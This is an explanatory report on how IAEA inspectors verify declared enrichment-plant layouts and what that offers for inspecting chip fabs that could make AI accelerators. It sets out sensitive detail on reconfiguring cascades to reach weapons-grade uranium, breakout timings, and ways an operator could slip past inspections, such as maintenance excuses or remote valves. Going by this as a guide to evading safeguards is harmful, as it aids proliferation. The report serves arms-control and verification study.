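# Verifying declared plant layouts: what IAEA checks on enrichment cascades offer for monitoring chip fabs

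## What a design inspection checks, and how a chip fab differs from an enrichment plant

In a design information verification (DIV) inspection, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, compares a plant with the design that the state declared for it. At a uranium enrichment plant, the main worry is that the operator could change the piping to make material for a bomb instead of fuel for a reactor. The IAEA carried out 676 of these inspections between July 2021 and June 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a website run by Hiroshima Prefecture, and counts them separately from the 2,262 ordinary inspections in that period.

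The method is relevant to AI because the most capable AI systems run on specialised chips that only a few factories can make. A state could declare what a chip factory, or fab, produces, and inspectors could check whether a declared line had switched to prohibited AI chips. No fab has ever had such an inspection under an international agreement, so the evidence comes from nuclear plants, from related fields such as chemical weapons inspection, and from what outsiders know about how fabs work.

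### Why the pipes matter

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. The IAEA classifies uranium below 20% as low enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

A gas centrifuge is a tall rotor that spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 molecules crowd towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, operators connect many of them in stages to form a cascade. Each stage sends its enriched gas to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one. Pipes called headers carry gas into and out of a cascade or a group of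 cascades. Fresh gas (feed) enters partway along the cascade, enriched gas (product) leaves from the last stage, and depleted gas (tails) leaves from the first.

How far a cascade can enrich uranium depends on how many stages are connected in series. If x is the fraction of uranium-235, each stage multiplies the ratio R = x/(1 − x) by a roughly constant factor q, so n stages multiply it by qⁿ. R is about 0.0072 for natural uranium and about 0.042 for 4% fuel, so a cascade making fuel has to raise R by a factor of about 5.8. If q is 1.3, a round number chosen for illustration, that takes seven stages. Going from natural uranium to 90%, where R is 9, takes about 27.

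If the 4% product is fed into a second, identical cascade, R rises by another factor of 5.8 and the gas comes out at nearly 20%. A third cascade takes it to about 58%, and a fourth to about 89%. An operator could therefore take four cascades that make reactor fuel in parallel, connect them in series, and produce uranium very close to weapons-grade without changing any centrifuges. In a real plant the flow of gas shrinks at each step, so the operator would put more cascades at the start of the chain than at the end. A change in the connections that alters the enrichment a plant can reach is called a reconfiguration.

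The operator can also enrich the uranium further without changing the pipes between cascades, by collecting the 4% product in cylinders and feeding it through the same cascade three more times. The hall would look much the same in a photograph before and after, which is one reason inspectors never rely on the layout alone.

Most of the enrichment effort, for which the standard measure is separative work, also comes early. Making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of separative work if the tails of the first step contain 0.3% uranium-235, and about 143 of those units are needed to reach 4%. Producing a stockpile of ordinary reactor fuel therefore completes about three-quarters of the work needed to turn natural uranium into bomb material.

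The IAEA sets its detection goals for uranium in significant quantities. *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) describes one significant quantity as roughly the amount of fissile material that a bomb requires. For HEU, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. For LEU, natural uranium and depleted uranium, which all need further enrichment first, it is the amount that contains 75 kg of uranium-235, or nearly two tonnes of uranium at 4% enrichment. Inspectors aim to detect the production and diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month, and the diversion of one of LEU within a year, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). These goals determine how often inspectors visit and how accurately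 they have to measure. No treaty in force sets a comparable figure for AI chips.

### From questionnaire to running plant

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements, in which they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The process starts with a declaration in which the state describes the plants that handle this material, using a form called the design information questionnaire (DIQ). The plant operator drafts the answers, and the national nuclear authority passes them to the IAEA.

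The 2020 version of the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* for enrichment plants has 30 numbered items. The operator attaches layout drawings, flow diagrams showing every feed, product, tails and waste point, and flow sheets for normal operation. The operator also states the plant's capacity in tonnes of separative work per year, its expected production, and the highest enrichment it could reach from natural uranium. The state therefore declares both what the plant can do and what the operator plans to do with it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that completing the questionnaire takes 360 hours. Outsiders seldom see a completed one, and an earlier edition, the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2013), is marked "confidential when completed".

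IAEA staff then compare the answers with engineering drawings, test data, photographs and magazine articles, and send questions back through the national authority. An official called the facility officer writes a verification plan for the plant, choosing from 16 kinds of activity that range from checking the location of buildings to looking for undeclared operations. The IAEA also draws up a list of essential equipment, which is the equipment the plant needs to do its declared job.

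The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for plant designers, explains that inspectors can begin visiting before builders pour any concrete. Early on, they photograph the work. Later they walk through the building with detailed plans, confirming the features shown and looking for any that the plans omit. They may visit every quarter or even every month during construction, because a basement or a pipe trench is much easier to check while it is still open. Before start-up they check the finished plant again, and the first nuclear material to arrive can be used to calibrate the measuring instruments.

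Once a plant is running, the IAEA re-examines the plant's design information at least once a year, usually around the annual stocktaking of uranium. The IAEA keeps the right to verify this information until it has confirmed that the nuclear material has been removed and that the essential equipment has been removed or no longer works.

Bean, Metcalf and Durst (2009), in *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards*, list what inspectors have to confirm over this whole period:

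- the name and location of the plant
- its outside dimensions and manner of construction
- the size of the main process areas, and the absence of undeclared space such as basements and pipe trenches
- the number, size and arrangement of the essential equipment, vessels and pipes
- the routes by which nuclear material enters, crosses and leaves the plant
- the places where material sits in storage or collects in the equipment
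- the instruments, both the operator's and the IAEA's, that measure it

In a cascade hall, a design inspection mostly checks the piping. Inspectors look for feed or withdrawal points that the state did not declare, undocumented pipes leading out of the area, and any rearrangement of the declared piping. In their guide for designers, Durst and colleagues therefore recommend labelled, colour-coded headers that an inspector can follow by eye, either overhead or under removable floor covers. They are firm that the IAEA does not need to see the rotors, the bearings or anything else inside the centrifuge casing. The signs of a reconfiguration are outside the machines, so inspectors can look for them without seeing the most closely guarded technology, which is inside.

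To notice a change, inspectors compare the hall with a baseline, a verified record of the plant in drawings, photographs or a 3D scan. At enrichment plants, the baseline has typically been an album of reference photographs, kept on site in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authority. Inspectors take the album out when they enter the hall, including on the short-notice visits known as limited frequency unannounced access (LFUA).

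The IAEA also uses the design information to decide where to draw the boundaries for uranium accounting, where to measure, and how often to inspect. These decisions form the basis of the safeguards approach, which the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as an internal document setting out the measures for a state or a plant, with their intensity and frequency. At an enrichment plant, the approach has to cover the theft of declared uranium, the secret production of extra LEU, and enrichment above the declared maximum. Inspectors address theft mainly through accounting. They weigh cylinders, sample their contents and compare the results with the operator's books. DIV matters more for the other two, where the operator misuses the plant itself.

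Even at enrichment plants, the IAEA has not relied on layout inspections alone. Inspectors can hold a radiation detector against a header pipe to find out whether HEU is flowing inside, or wipe surfaces in the hall and send the cloth to a laboratory that looks for HEU particles. If an operator recycled LEU through an unchanged cascade, the layout would still match the inspectors' photographs, but the swipe test could still reveal the HEU. Any claim about what layout inspections achieve in nuclear safeguards has to allow for these other measures.

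The inspections have also been less systematic than they look on paper. In 2009, Bean and colleagues reported on a workshop that included former IAEA inspectors. They found that the work still depended mostly on hand tools, blueprints and visual observation, and that its quality varied with the inspector's experience. Reference material was often locked away somewhere other than the place being inspected. These findings are old, and better tools existed even then.

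### The duty to report changes first

A baseline is only useful if the state has to report planned departures from it. The model agreement that most states have signed requires them to provide design information for a new plant as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. A set of subsidiary arrangements spells out how the agreement applies in practice. Under the original wording of one provision in these arrangements, Code 3.1, a state normally had until 180 days before the first nuclear material entered the plant to provide this information. It could therefore almost finish building an enrichment plant before it had to tell anyone.

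The IAEA's Board of Governors closed that gap in 1992 by calling on states to supply preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a plant, authorise its construction or modify an existing one. The rewritten provision is known as modified Code 3.1. For an existing plant, the state updates its questionnaire with a written addendum, and the workshop report by Durst and colleagues states that it must do this before the change takes place.

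This rule makes the inspector's job much easier, because an inspector who finds an undeclared pipe between two cascades doesn't have to show that the operator meant to use it for something forbidden. The undeclared pipe is already a problem, as in the dispute over Iran's Fordow plant in 2023.

The duty covers changes relevant to safeguards, such as joining two headers, which alters what the plant can do. It does not cover ordinary upkeep, such as replacing a broken centrifuge with an identical one. The distinction is reasonably clear for enrichment because there are a limited number of ways to raise the concentration of uranium-235. A similar rule for another industry would need its own definition of a relevant change.

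### A fab in the same terms

A fab makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, usually 300 mm across in modern plants. Its main room is a cleanroom, a large hall with filtered air and tools arranged in bays. A tool is one machine, such as a lithography scanner that projects a pattern onto the wafer, an etcher that removes material, or a deposition chamber that adds it. A large fab has hundreds of tools, often with several of each kind so that work can continue when one is out of service.

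Wafers move through the fab in batches called lots, usually of 25, each in a sealed pod. Small software-controlled vehicles carry the pods from tool to tool on rails under the ceiling. This overhead transport system is a fab's closest equivalent to the headers of a cascade hall, but the rails lead practically everywhere. The pipes in a cascade hall fix the route of the uranium gas, whereas a lot can go to any suitable tool that is free, and a different lot can take another route an hour later with no change to the building.

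Lots also return to the same tools repeatedly, because tools build up a chip layer by layer and most layers need a similar round of depositing, patterning, etching, cleaning and measuring. The same lot may pass through the same group of scanners dozens of times. An advanced processor takes something like a thousand steps and around three months to make. At any moment, a fab may hold many different products at different stages, all sharing tools. An inspector standing in a bay would see pods arriving and leaving, but might not be able to tell from the outside of a pod which chip was being made.

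Several terms describe what makes one product different from another:

- A **recipe** is the stored settings, such as temperature, gas flow and time, that a tool applies to a given lot.
- A **process flow** is the ordered list of steps, tools and recipes that turns a blank wafer into a given chip.
- A **reticle**, also called a mask, is the patterned plate that a scanner projects onto the wafer. It is specific to one layer of one chip design, so a complex chip needs a set of dozens.
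- A **process node** is a generation of manufacturing technology with a label such as "7 nanometre". The label no longer matches any particular dimension on the chip, and many different designs can share one node.
- A **die** is a single chip on the wafer, before packaging.

An **AI accelerator** is a chip built for training or running large AI models. In almost all data-centre accelerators, the processor sits beside **high-bandwidth memory (HBM)**, which consists of memory dies stacked so that data can move in and out very quickly. **Advanced packaging** joins processor dies and memory stacks closely in one package. It happens after the wafer has left the fab, often in another building or country, and the memory usually comes from a different manufacturer. An enrichment plant ships a finished product in a cylinder that inspectors can weigh and sample at the gate, whereas a logic fab ships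 wafers full of dies that are not yet working accelerators.

Flexibility is probably the deepest difference. In its advice to designers of enrichment plants, the IAEA acknowledges that a flexible layout helps the operator but makes it harder for inspectors to verify how the plant is running. It recommends few openings into the process area and no valves on header pipes where inspectors cannot easily reach them. A fab owner wants close to the opposite, because the tools are extremely expensive and lose money when idle. Fab engineers also routinely adjust recipes, bring in new tools and start new designs, so a duty to report every modification in advance would overwhelm inspectors with notices. A narrower duty would need a definition of the changes that matter.

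Enrichment plants and fabs also differ in what they need to keep secret. An enrichment plant can hide its centrifuge designs and still let inspectors follow the pipes. A fab's recipes, process flows and reticles determine which chip it makes, and they are also among the most valuable secrets of the company and its customers. Fab inspectors would also have no single number to measure. Enrichment is one percentage, which a detector can read through a pipe wall, but a prohibited chip would first need a definition, probably one that combined several properties, such as computing speed and memory bandwidth.

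An inspection could still be useful. Scanners, etchers and transport rails are large, and inspectors could photograph, count and map them much as they do centrifuges and headers. Suppose a state declared every bay and tool in a fab on a questionnaire, and inspectors verified the declaration and kept the record under seal. If the operator then tried to make forbidden AI accelerators there, which of the necessary changes could inspectors see?

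## How inspectors gained access to cascade halls in the 1980s

Inspectors must see a plant's headers to compare them with its declared design, but in the 1970s the owners of centrifuge plants were unwilling to let inspectors into the cascade halls. The two sides took more than a decade to agree on rules for entry. Their agreement is a useful precedent for fabs because the owners accepted inspection of plants whose machines they were determined to keep secret.

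### The refusal at Almelo

The argument came to a head at Almelo in the Netherlands, at a plant run by Urenco, an enrichment company set up by the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands. After the safeguards agreement came into force, the IAEA sent an inspector to ask for entry. The inspector was refused, and "all hell breaks loose," as a former IAEA negotiator recalls in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, part of an oral history series from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

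The owners worried that a visitor who understood what he saw could pass trade secrets to a competitor or help another country build centrifuges for a bomb. Another country had already obtained centrifuge designs without any inspector's help. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took them home to Pakistan. According to *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), only some nuclear-weapon states and a few other stable countries had the technology before Khan's network spread it.

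The inspectors replied that from outside the hall they could weigh and sample the cylinders the operator showed them, but they couldn't give other states any assurance that the plant was not enriching uranium beyond the declared level.

In November 1980, six states with centrifuge technology entered the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. The six were the three Urenco partners, the United States, Japan and Australia. The dispute was over Urenco's plant at Almelo, but Urenco also enriched uranium at Capenhurst in England. Japan had a pilot plant at Ningyo-toge, the United States was planning a very large plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Australia had only a research programme.

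The three Urenco partners spent much of the first year of the talks trying to form a common position, and sometimes failed entirely. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reconstructs that year from documents released by the American, British and German governments. By late 1981 the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would settle the inspection rules for Almelo with the inspectorates on their own, against their partners' wishes. Walker concedes that joint ownership probably slowed the talks, but he still thinks the outcome was better than a separate Dutch deal would have been, because the partnership made it harder for any one of the three to misuse the technology.

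### Ten ways to inspect one plant

Each delegation could bring its own analysis to the project's working teams. The American analysis, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), used the Portsmouth plant as its example. The plans called for eight process buildings with 48 cascades each, and the government had authorised the first two buildings. Gordon and colleagues asked what inspectors could learn from five places: the cascade floor, the utility bays at the ends of the building, the overhead cranes, the roof, and ports cut into the outside wall.

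They listed 290 combinations of purpose, instrument, place and method of use. They threw out 206 as irrelevant, impractical or ineffective, and merged the other 84 into ten strategies. Each row below covers two strategies.

| Where inspectors could go | Instruments | Estimated visits inside the building |
|---|---|---|
| The roof, or the outside of the end wall | Radiation monitors pointed inwards | Few or none |
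| Nowhere near the cascades | Monitors that plant staff install or carry, with remote checks on where they are | Few or none |
| The cranes or the cascade floor | Fixed monitors | Quarterly to annually |
| The cranes or the cascade floor | Fixed and portable monitors | Quarterly |
| The cranes or the cascade floor | Portable monitors | Weekly to monthly |

Some of these options were rather contrived. In one, an escort would take the inspector up a covered stairway to an overhead crane. The crew would drive the crane wherever the inspector asked and lower a detector onto the centrifuges, so the inspector could get a measurement without walking among them.

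Gordon and colleagues judged that frequent visits to the cascade floor with portable instruments offered the best chance of catching misuse but also carried the greatest risk of giving away technology. This ranking is a specialist judgement, since they did not measure how well any strategy would work, and they warned that some might turn out to be impractical.

The team was more definite about visual inspection. It is a primary way to check that the design matches the declaration, but it can't show whether HEU is present. A radiation monitor can detect HEU but can't confirm a layout, so a suitable monitor combined with visual inspection could serve both purposes. Visual inspection alone would require frequent, direct access, and the team thought an inspector with that access should bring instruments anyway.

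The team considered having one of the operator's employees carry a video camera round the hall while the inspector waited outside and dictated the route. They rejected the idea because the operator would control the camera, the recorder and the thing being filmed, and could easily pass off one place as another. They considered fixed cameras acceptable because the inspector would know where they were and what they could see. Anyone designing a remote inspection for a fab would face the same objection to filming controlled by the operator.

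### The rules for a visit

The project concluded on 4 February 1983. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, an account based on the project's own text, recommends limited frequency unannounced access (LFUA) as the best solution for commercial plants in states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under LFUA, inspectors would make a few surprise visits to the cascade halls each year and do their other work, such as checking cylinders, outside the halls.

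The conference paper *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that all the technology holders were to accept the same approach. Equal treatment probably helped the owners to agree. The United States and Britain, as nuclear-weapon states, had no duty under the treaty to accept inspection, and an owner elsewhere would have resented opening its halls to inspectors if a competitor did not.

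The IAEA chooses the day and tells the national authority, and inspectors must be able to enter the hall within two hours. In that time an operator can cover an instrument display or put away a dismantled machine, but would struggle to disconnect a set of cascades and restore the declared piping. Durst and colleagues report that in some countries the agreed arrangements rule out unannounced visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, so the operator knows some of the times when inspectors will not come.

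The number of visits depends on the plant's size, because a bigger plant can make a bomb's worth of HEU sooner. Boyer gives 4 to 12 visits a year for plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, and Durst and colleagues give a general range of 4 to 14. By Boyer's figures, making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5.4 tonnes of separative work. If every centrifuge worked towards it without losses, a plant of 10 tonnes a year would need more than six months, and a plant of 1,000 tonnes a year about two days.

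Both sides compromised. Inspectors got onto the cascade floor with portable instruments, which the American team had rated the most effective option, but they got fewer visits than the weekly to monthly schedule the team had estimated for it. A plant at the bottom of the range gets one visit a quarter. The team had thought quarterly visits might be enough where fixed monitors ran between them, but operators and national authorities have generally kept IAEA cameras out of cascade halls.

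Besides looking over the piping, inspectors can hold a radiation detector against a header. The project's members wanted this to be a "go/no-go" test, in which the instrument shows only whether the gas is below 20% enrichment. Such a test checks for HEU while revealing little about how well the cascade performs.

For the first decade or so, inspectors in cascade halls relied mainly on a radiation detector and a set of photographs. The IAEA's criteria also allow inspectors to take gas samples from the cascade hall, but Durst and colleagues write that operators seldom permit it. Swipe sampling came into use only in 1996.

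### The album and the route

Inspectors compared the piping with the baseline album of photographs. The album was sensitive because it had to be detailed enough to reveal a new pipe, so it stayed at the plant under both seals. This prevented the IAEA from taking pictures of a secret plant back to Vienna. The state could not replace a photograph without breaking the IAEA's seal.

The method costs little and does not rely on the operator's memory or records, but it depends on how closely and patiently the inspector looks. At Portsmouth, rows of piping, valves, cables and instrument packages would have run between the centrifuges, and Gordon and colleagues described the floor as very crowded. A photograph shows the hall from only one position, so a bundle of pipes may hide a short connecting one. The IAEA has since begun using 3D laser scans, which record far more of a hall.

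The operator and the IAEA also agree in advance where the inspector may walk. In its 2019 guide for plant designers, the IAEA sorts activities in the hall into those inspectors carry out, those they may watch, and those the operator should conceal. A well-planned route lets inspectors see all the piping they need to see while keeping the enrichment technology out of view. The guide advises designers to keep the hall uncluttered, put sampling points where inspectors can reach them, and avoid using portable equipment in areas inspectors might visit, presumably because a portable pump or cylinder could look like an undeclared withdrawal point.

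The guide allows curtains and covers, known as shrouding, only when the operator can't protect a secret by keeping inspectors out of that spot. An inspector cannot tell whether a cover hides a trade secret or a forbidden pipe, so every cover weakens the inspection. Durst and colleagues discuss the same problem for complementary access, a separate kind of short-notice visit under a later and broader safeguards agreement. If the operator hides so much that inspectors cannot do their job, the IAEA normally returns once the two sides have clarified the limits, and the matter can go as far as its Board of Governors.

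### What happens between visits

An operator who wanted to cheat would try to start and finish between two visits. Boyer worked through an example for Iran's Natanz plant as it stood in 2014, with about 9,000 fairly weak centrifuges, in which the operator fed the stock of 3.5% uranium back through the plant three times. The first pass would take 104 days and reach 19.2%, the second would take 11 days and reach 61%, and the third would take 2 days and reach 91%, with enough uranium for one bomb.

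During the 104 days of the first pass, the gas would stay just below 20%, so a go/no-go detector could catch the operator only in the last 13 days. If visits fall at random times, the chance that at least one lands in those 13 days is about 35% with an average of 12 visits a year and about 13% with 4. If inspectors could also recognise the first pass, the window would be the whole 117 days, and the chances would rise to about 98% and 72%. Swipe samples would help them recognise it, since they can reveal any enrichment above the declared maximum. Routine cylinder checks would help too, because the operator would have to take declared product out of storage to feed it back in.

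The project designed its rules for plants that were running, under construction or firmly planned at the time, and larger plants are harder to cover. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) describes how an operator could tell the IAEA that part of a large plant was shut for maintenance and rearrange it during the shutdown. Inspectors could check with an unannounced visit, but each visit takes time and money from both sides, and they could hardly go every time a plant reported maintenance. Goldston, Walker and Glaser therefore suggest automatic instruments and seals that would show the IAEA when a visit was worthwhile.

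Some changes to how a cascade is used might not be visible. Hunt, in *Integrated Safeguards Concepts for Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plants*, warns that an operator could make HEU by misusing the valves, sampling ports and flanges that a plant already has, and that newer cascades are more flexible because operators want to produce a range of enrichments efficiently. An album shows where the valves are but is much less help in working out which way the gas is flowing.

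Despite these gaps, the IAEA was still using the same basic approach in 2009, with some additions. The owners had not had to explain their centrifuges to anyone, because inspectors could check how the cascades were connected without learning how the machines worked.

Fab inspectors could try the same division by mapping the tools and rails without opening a tool or reading a recipe. This could reveal a switch to prohibited chips only if the switch changed the layout, as joining cascades in series changes the header pipes.

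## A 2016 study of how fast a large plant could be rearranged

Inspectors will only notice a changed header pipe if they arrive in time. In 2016, Robert Goldston, Mark Walker and other colleagues at Princeton University estimated how much weapons-grade uranium a large commercial plant could make before inspectors arrived, and proposed instruments that could warn the IAEA between visits. Walker and Goldston published revised figures in a journal article in 2017.

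### The reference plant

The estimates are for an imaginary plant that Eric Smith, Alain Lebrun and Rocco Labella described in a 2013 article on safeguards instruments. Its capacity is 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year, enough to supply about 30 large power reactors. Separative work measures enrichment effort, so a tonne of it is not a tonne of uranium.

The plant has eight units of ten cascades each. The Princeton team assumed 1,000 centrifuges per cascade, or 80,000 in all. Each unit has its own stations, where staff attach cylinders to feed gas in or draw it off. It also has its own header connection area, where the pipes from the ten cascades join larger pipes that serve the whole unit.

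Several real plants are about this big. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) lists capacities of 5,100 tonnes a year for Almelo, 4,900 for Eunice in the United States and 3,600 for Gronau in Germany. All three are expanding, and Almelo should reach about 6,600 by 2030. The largest plant in the world, at Novouralsk in Russia, had a capacity of more than 13,000 tonnes a year in 2017.

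### From nine bombs' worth a day to seventeen a month

Making one significant quantity of HEU from 5% enriched uranium takes about 1.2 tonnes of separative work. Simple division suggests that the reference plant could make about nine significant quantities a day while its stock of 5% uranium lasted. A month's production of 5% uranium would last about nine days and yield about 80 significant quantities.

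A real operator would do much worse, because cascades built to make reactor fuel have the wrong proportions for higher enrichments. Gas at different enrichments mixes inside them, which wastes some of the separative work. Rebuilding the cascades would avoid this loss, but it would take time and labour, and someone might notice. The Princeton team therefore imagined an operator in a hurry, who leaves every cascade intact and changes only the connections between cascades in the same unit. In the 2016 version, this operator also sets aside the depleted gas from the later steps, although it still contains a lot of uranium-235.

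| Case | HEU produced, in significant quantities |
|---|---|
| Idealised: whole plant, one month's stock of 5% uranium | About 80 in 9 days |
| 2016: whole plant rearranged, same stock | 13 in 3 days |
| 2017: whole plant rearranged, same stock, depleted gas fed back in | About 29 in a week |
| 2016: one unit rearranged, the other seven feeding it | 12 a month |
| 2016: the same, with ten days of stored product | 17 a month |
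| 2017: two units rearranged, the other six feeding them | About 31 a month |

In the best-known case, the operator would produce enough material for 17 bombs a month, or roughly one every two days. This case is probably also the most worrying for inspectors, because seven-eighths of the plant would go on working as declared.

The 2016 estimates are lower than the idealised ones by factors of about two to six. When the operator rearranges the whole plant, the estimated rate is about half the idealised rate, and the yield from the same stock is about a sixth of the idealised yield. When the operator has no stored product and must start from natural uranium, the 2016 estimate is 12 significant quantities a month, compared with about 60 for an idealised plant.

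Much of the gap comes from the decision to set the depleted gas aside. In the 2017 article, Walker and Goldston let the operator run it through the plant again, which more than doubled the yield from a month's stock. *The Fire Next Time* (2017), an editors' summary in Science & Global Security, gives a range of enough material for about 3 to 30 weapons in roughly a week, for plants with capacities from 500 to 4,000 tonnes a year.

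These times leave out the repiping. Once the operator restarted the gas, the last cascade would reach 90% enrichment after about six hours and settle within twelve. Walker and Goldston judged that the repiping might take hours or a few days, but nobody had timed such a job. The model also ignores some losses that could matter at high enrichment, and the operator would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon. The 2016 paper describes its scenarios as giving "only a qualitative sense" of the problem.

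Even so, inspectors would have far less time than in Boyer's example for the much smaller Natanz plant, where they had 117 days to catch the operator. If they make 12 surprise visits a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within a given week is about 21%, or 28% if repiping adds three days. Fab inspectors would have longer, because a wafer spends months in production.

### An interrupted flow, and an excuse for it

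To rearrange a unit, the operator has to stop the flow of gas through it. Even after a restart, signs of the change would be visible outside the cascade hall. The product header would carry less than a tenth of its usual flow. Staff would bring enriched uranium out of storage, or carry it from the withdrawal stations back to the feed stations, which doesn't happen in normal operation. Shipments of reactor fuel would shrink or stop.

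Smith, Lebrun and Labella had already proposed three instruments that could pick up some of these signs:

- An **online enrichment monitor** sits on a unit's header pipe. It measures gamma rays from uranium-235, and uses the gas pressure and temperature to work out how much uranium there is in total. The ratio gives the enrichment. The reference plant would need 24 of them, for the feed, product and tails headers of all eight units.
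- **Load-cell monitoring** uses the scales under the cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations. A feed cylinder that stops getting lighter, or a product cylinder that fills too slowly, means that the flow has changed.
- An **unattended cylinder verification station** weighs each cylinder and measures its uranium-235 as it enters or leaves the plant.

Together, these instruments would let the IAEA check in nearly real time that the uranium going into each unit matched the uranium coming out. But the scales belong to the operator, who could falsify the readings. The Princeton team therefore wanted the IAEA to have its own flow meters on the headers, under its own seal. The simplest kind measures the pressure drop across a narrow section of pipe, so part of it has to be fitted inside the operator's pipe. Other methods could work from outside but are more complicated.

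An operator could get around all of this by telling the IAEA that the unit was offline for maintenance. The flow would stop, as it does in any real shutdown, so maintenance would plausibly explain the readings from every instrument. If shutdowns were frequent, as they might be during startup or routine preventive maintenance, inspectors could hardly check each one with a surprise visit.

The excuse would be even easier to use in a fab, where the owner regularly takes tools out of service, so inspectors would learn very little from a signal that a tool had stopped running.

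### Detecting the repiping itself

Goldston and colleagues responded by looking for signs that would reveal a rearrangement even in a supposedly idle unit. Some of their ideas need little new technology.

An enrichment plant has sampling ports, where staff can draw gas from a pipe. An operator could use some of these ports to connect cascades in a new way. Because the state declares the ports in its questionnaire and inspectors verify them, the IAEA could work out which ones could be used this way and fit them with electronic seals that send a signal when someone opens the port. The operator would agree to announce each use in advance. One opened port would mean little, but an unusual number in a unit that was down for maintenance would give inspectors a reason to visit.

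If the operator cut into the pipes instead, some uranium hexafluoride would probably escape. It reacts immediately with moisture in the air, forming a uranium-bearing dust and hydrogen fluoride gas. The dust would not yet reveal undeclared enrichment, because its uranium would be no more enriched than the plant had declared. The hydrogen fluoride would be just as good a sign that someone had opened a pipe, and it spreads further and is easier to detect quickly. Commercial detectors shine a laser through the air and can cover more than 100 metres. Staff may also release a little of the gas when they change cylinders, so the designers would have to place the detectors carefully. Walker and Goldston added that someone would need to study how far an operator could prevent the release.

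Cameras could watch the pipes directly, but operators object to having them in cascade halls. Goldston and colleagues therefore suggested a camera that never sends a picture. Its software would continuously compare the view with the verified one, as an inspector does with the photograph album, and report only that the piping had changed or that people were present. A simpler but weaker version would use motion detectors, which would show that someone was working near the pipes but would not record the pipes themselves.

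A fab owner might find a change report of this kind easier to accept than ordinary video. The owner would still need to confirm that the software couldn't leak images, and the inspectors would need to confirm that it hadn't been set up to ignore a particular change. The Princeton proposal doesn't settle how they would do this.

A camera also wouldn't help if the plant already had the necessary connections. Walker and Goldston pointed out that remotely operated valves could rearrange cascades with no visible sign. Seals on the ports and hydrogen fluoride detectors wouldn't reveal this either, because nobody would have opened anything. Inspectors would have to rely on measuring the gas or finding the cylinders that held it.

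An operator who wanted to avoid the monitored feed and withdrawal stations would have to put cylinders somewhere else, perhaps in the cascade hall. The gas inside the centrifuges is so thin that its neutrons are hard to measure, but a cylinder holding kilograms of HEU gives off enough to detect easily. The IAEA could install neutron and gamma-ray detectors at the doorways, or inspectors could carry them during a visit. More speculatively, a robot could patrol with a detector, on the floor or on overhead rails. It would also report if someone kept it out of an area it normally visited.

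### Two bits every six hours

Operators worry about how much data leaves the plant, and how often. The team suggested that each instrument might need to send only two bits, perhaps every six hours. One bit would indicate whether the instrument was working, and the other would indicate either "nominal operation" or "human verification required".

A yes-or-no message reveals almost nothing about how the plant runs, but it also omits detail that might help the IAEA tell a legitimate shutdown from an illicit one. Walker and Goldston acknowledged that claiming maintenance is an especially effective excuse when instruments send only yes or no.

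False alarms would be a serious problem. The 24 enrichment monitors in the reference plant would each send four messages a day, or about 35,000 a year in total. If one in a thousand wrongly called for an inspector, those instruments alone would produce about 35 false alarms a year, while inspectors normally make 4 to 14 surprise visits. Operators would soon object, and the IAEA might start to ignore the warnings. The team insisted on extremely low false alarm rates and wanted instruments to prompt visits very rarely.

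The 2016 study predicted that the IAEA would look for several independent warnings before sending inspectors. This works well for filtering out false alarms from random faults, since two unrelated instruments will seldom fail together. It works less well for maintenance, which can interrupt the flow, open a port and bring people near the pipes in the same afternoon. A declared maintenance schedule would help, because inspectors could compare the warnings with the announced work.

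The 2017 abstract by Walker and Goldston recommends choosing the instruments for each plant according to its characteristics and the ways the host state might plausibly try to get bomb material. They also saw a benefit for operators, who could ship a cylinder of reactor fuel without waiting for an inspector if the instruments were able to verify it.

### Which tools came into use

The enrichment monitor was the first to reach a working plant. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) reported that IAEA staff had installed several measuring points by 2016. The instrument was designed to sit outside the cascade hall, where technicians could reach it without seeing the centrifuges. The first one went into Iran's Natanz plant that year, under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers.

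From February 2021, Iran kept the monitor's data under seal inside the country, so the IAEA could not use them. In June 2022, Iran announced that it would remove the monitor, saying that it went beyond the country's safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, confirmed the removal the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). Iran had accepted the monitor voluntarily, so the IAEA could not keep it there when relations worsened.

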